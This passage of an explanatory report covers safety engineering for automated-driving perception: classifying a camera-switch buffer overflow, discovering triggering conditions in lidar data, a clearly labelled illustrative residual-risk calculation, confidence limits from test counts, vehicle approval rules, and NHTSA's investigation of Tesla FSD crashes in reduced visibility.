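The classification therefore depends on what the developer required of the switch. If the switch had to forward both streams without loss whenever the cameras send, the buffer is a design fault, because it holds less than the roughly 3.1 megabytes needed. If nobody considered that the cameras might send together, the specification is insufficient, which ISO 21448 also covers.

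Treating the overflow as a fault under ISO 26262 is the more practical choice. The developer decides how much data the sensors send, so an engineer can calculate the worst case and prevent the overflow, whereas nobody can prevent rain. Developers still need to test how the perception network responds to missing rows, because other faults can cause the same gap. Each team may leave the problem to the other, because the network's developers may assume that every frame arrives whole and the engineers responsible for the switch may regard an occasional loss as normal.

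### Finding conditions that nobody listed

Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, searched for unknown conditions that limit perception in data recorded mostly on European motorways by a car with four lidars. Two experts first drew a diagram of what might make the detection network miss an object. It included objects partly hidden or cut off at the edge of the view, and reflections, which depend on the weather because it affects the state of the road and the light. A program then estimated the probability of each outcome under each combination of conditions by counting cases in the training data, which made the diagram a Bayesian network.

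The program used these probabilities to look for improbable outcomes in the test data. For example, if the detector missed 2% of fully visible cars without reflections in the training data, the program gave a miss of this kind in the test data a probability of 0.02. It counted an outcome as rare if 5% or less of the training data had outcomes at least as improbable, and it flagged any scene in which more than 5% of the outcomes were rare.

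On average, it flagged 3.68% of the test scenes, few enough for people to inspect. The experts examined 62 scenes that stood out because of missed objects and found no explanation for 29. In the other 33, they most often noted dense traffic and the vehicles' dimensions, and in a few cases cars loaded on a trailer or labeling errors.

They then added some of these candidates to the diagram to check whether fewer scenes stood out. Adding traffic density reduced the number by about 25%, so they accepted it as a new triggering condition. Adding whether a vehicle was parked or moving raised the number by 29%, so they rejected it. They could not reach a conclusion about the difference between motorways and towns, because only 863 of about 200,500 data points came from towns.

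None of the new conditions concerned rain or dirt. Weather was already in the diagram, but dirt on the sensor cover was not, and the method could easily overlook it because the data was split at random into training and test sets. If a film of dirt lay on the cover during a whole drive and scenes from that drive ended up in both sets, the extra misses would look normal. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that test data often closely resembles training data and that they can't prove their list is complete. A developer therefore also needs the part-by-part analysis of the sensor described earlier.

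### From one condition to the remaining risk

None of the soiling studies tested low sun on a dirty windscreen, a condition that optics predicts. The following numbers are invented to illustrate a possible argument for a driverless car.

The developer first estimates how often the condition occurs, in this example low sun on a dirty windscreen. If the sun is low ahead for 3% of the distance and the glass is dirty for 4%, both occur together for 0.12% of the distance, provided they are independent. A fleet that records both together might find 0.2%, because insects collect on windscreens in dry summer weather, when the sun also shines more often. If, once every 100,000 kilometres, a pedestrian steps out so suddenly that only immediate braking prevents a collision, then at 0.2% this happens in low sun on dirty glass 20 times per billion kilometres.

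Next, tests show that the car brakes too late in 30% of these encounters, compared with almost none through clean glass. The developer adds a monitor that detects glare and dirt and slows the car from 50 to 25 kilometres an hour. With the braking values used earlier, the stopping distance shrinks from 16.2 metres to 5.1. If the monitor detects the condition in 95% of cases and 2% of the encounters at the lower speed still end in a collision, the risk falls to about a ninth:

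| Design | Encounters that end in a collision | Collisions per billion km |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor | 30% | 6 |
| Monitor, independent errors | 3.4% | 0.7 |
| Monitor, shared cause of errors | 6.4% | 1.3 |

The last row assumes that the glare that makes the monitor fail is also the worst for the detector, so that 90% of encounters without a warning end in a collision instead of 30%. If the developer's limit for this condition is one collision per billion kilometres, the design meets it when the errors of the monitor and the detector are independent, but not when they share a cause. A monitor that uses the same camera image as the detector makes a shared cause more likely.

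The monitor also creates a risk of unnecessary slowdowns, each of which may surprise the driver behind. If it raises a false alarm on 1% of the remaining distance, about five out of six slowdowns are unnecessary. The developer therefore has to judge both risks together when setting the alarm threshold.

### How much a series of successful tests proves

If each test fails independently with probability *p*, then *n* tests in a row succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester sets this probability to 5% to find the highest failure rate consistent with *n* straight successes at 95% confidence. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this limit is approximately 3/*n* for large *n*.

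| Tests without a failure | Upper limit for the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Three hundred clean runs therefore show only that the failure rate is below 1%. One failure in 300 runs raises that limit to 1.6%. The fine-tuned steering network's three successful drives with real mud are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. The test plan for emergency braking has five approaches per combination, and even if all five succeed, the failure rate could be as high as 45%.

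The formula assumes independent tests, but frames from one drive are not independent. Neighbouring frames show the same pedestrian, street, light and stain, so if the network misses the pedestrian in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next. Statisticians estimate the number of independent tests with *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)·*r*), where *n* is the total number of frames, *m* is the number of frames per approach and *r* is the correlation between them. The 200 recorded approaches in the test plan contain 90 frames each, or 18,000 in all. With a correlation of 0.9, these count as about 222 independent frames, and the limit is 1.4%, compared with 0.017% if every frame were counted as a test.

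Two hundred approaches behind the same stained windscreen test the system with many pedestrians but only one stain, so they provide less evidence about dirt than 200 approaches with different stains would. Adee and colleagues group their lidar data by scene because objects in the same scene tend to be alike. Testers may similarly have to group data on dirt by windscreen and data on rain by storm.

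A fleet can rarely drive far enough on public roads to show that a vehicle is safe to release. To show a rate below one collision per billion kilometres, it would have to cover 3 billion kilometres without a collision. A hundred cars driving day and night at 50 kilometres an hour would need 68 years, and any major software change in that time would weaken the evidence from earlier drives.

Dividing the risk into parts makes testing manageable. In the low-sun example, 59 independent tests without a miss would show that the monitor overlooks fewer than 5% of cases, and 149 encounters without a collision would show a collision rate below 2% at the lower speed. The system would have to be much better than these limits to have a good chance of passing. If its true collision rate were exactly 2%, it would complete all 149 encounters without a collision only one time in 20.

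Testing a car in one specific condition requires fewer tests, but the result then depends on the estimated frequency of that condition and on how closely the tests resemble the road. If low sun on dirty glass is five times as common as assumed, collisions in that condition will be five times as common as predicted, however many tests the car has passed.

### What the rules require

Regulators can draw on standards such as ISO 21448, but these standards are not laws. Under the UN system, which the EU applies, an authority approves a type of vehicle before it goes on sale.

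UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorways. The manufacturer must explain how the system detects conditions that shorten its detection range and how it compensates, for example by preventing activation, driving more slowly or returning control to the driver. It must also provide evidence that wear and ageing will not reduce sensor performance below the required minimum. Except in a severe failure, the driver has at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car begins to stop by itself. At 130 kilometres an hour, the car travels 361 metres in that time, so it still needs usable sensor data after it detects that its detection range is shrinking.

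In January 2026, a UN working party agreed on a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general, with a vote planned for June. The draft relies less on a fixed list of tests and calls for a documented safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring after the vehicles are on the road.

EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets separate approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer has to define the operational design domain (ODD), and the system must recognise when the vehicle is about to leave it and bring the vehicle to a safe condition. If the ODD excludes heavy rain, for instance, the vehicle needs a way to measure rain or its effect on the sensors.

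In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles without prior government approval. The federal standard for automatic emergency braking was issued in 2024, with an original compliance date of September 2029 for most new light vehicles. It requires the system to monitor itself continuously for malfunctions, expressly including those that result only from a blocked sensor, and to warn the driver of them. However, the braking tests take place in dry weather and clear air, so they do not measure how well a car brakes for a pedestrian in rain or with a dirty windscreen.

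### Tesla's crashes in reduced visibility

The United States does not require approval before a vehicle is released, so much of the public scrutiny there happens once vehicles are on the road. On 17 October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after reports of four crashes in reduced visibility. FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras and must be supervised by the driver. The investigation concerns the part of the system that should recognise a degraded camera view and warn the driver.

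By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. According to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

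The fatal crash took place in November 2023. Tesla submitted its report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

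On 18 March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and six more recent incidents. The agency is concerned about both the original detection system and the updated one.

In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Many are for figures that a safety argument would need anyway. These include the maximum detection distance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, the number of training images with such conditions, and how often the monitor missed a degraded view or raised a false alarm. Tesla must also state how much time passes between an obstruction's appearance, its detection, the warning and the system's shutoff. Another request concerns a 2024 change that turned the warning from red to yellow and removed its chime.

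Nine crashes do not give a crash rate, so the letter also asks for the distance driven each month with and without FSD. Even with these distances, dirt on the glass would be hard to separate from the other causes. The letter defines reduced visibility mainly by airborne matter and light, and excludes conditions the vehicle can clear, for example with its wipers. It does ask about a December 2024 update meant to improve camera cleaning and the handling of blocked views.

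On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla claimed that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the loss of performance from glare. Better use of the raw sensor values could help in strong light, but not where the pixels are saturated. Outsiders cannot check most of the company's evidence. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire response, so no public version exists.

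The agency is also examining how Tesla balances missed warnings against false alarms, and has asked whether changes to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility led to more missed detections. On the date of the letter containing that request, the agency closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

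Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of the requests to 23 September. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, which covers a crash in October 2026, describes the investigation as still under way.

TTNews reported that the engineering analysis could provide the basis for a recall. An earlier analysis of Tesla's Autopilot ended after the company recalled all vehicles with the system because the system's controls did not do enough to prevent misuse. When NHTSA closed that case, it opened another inquiry into whether the remedy worked.
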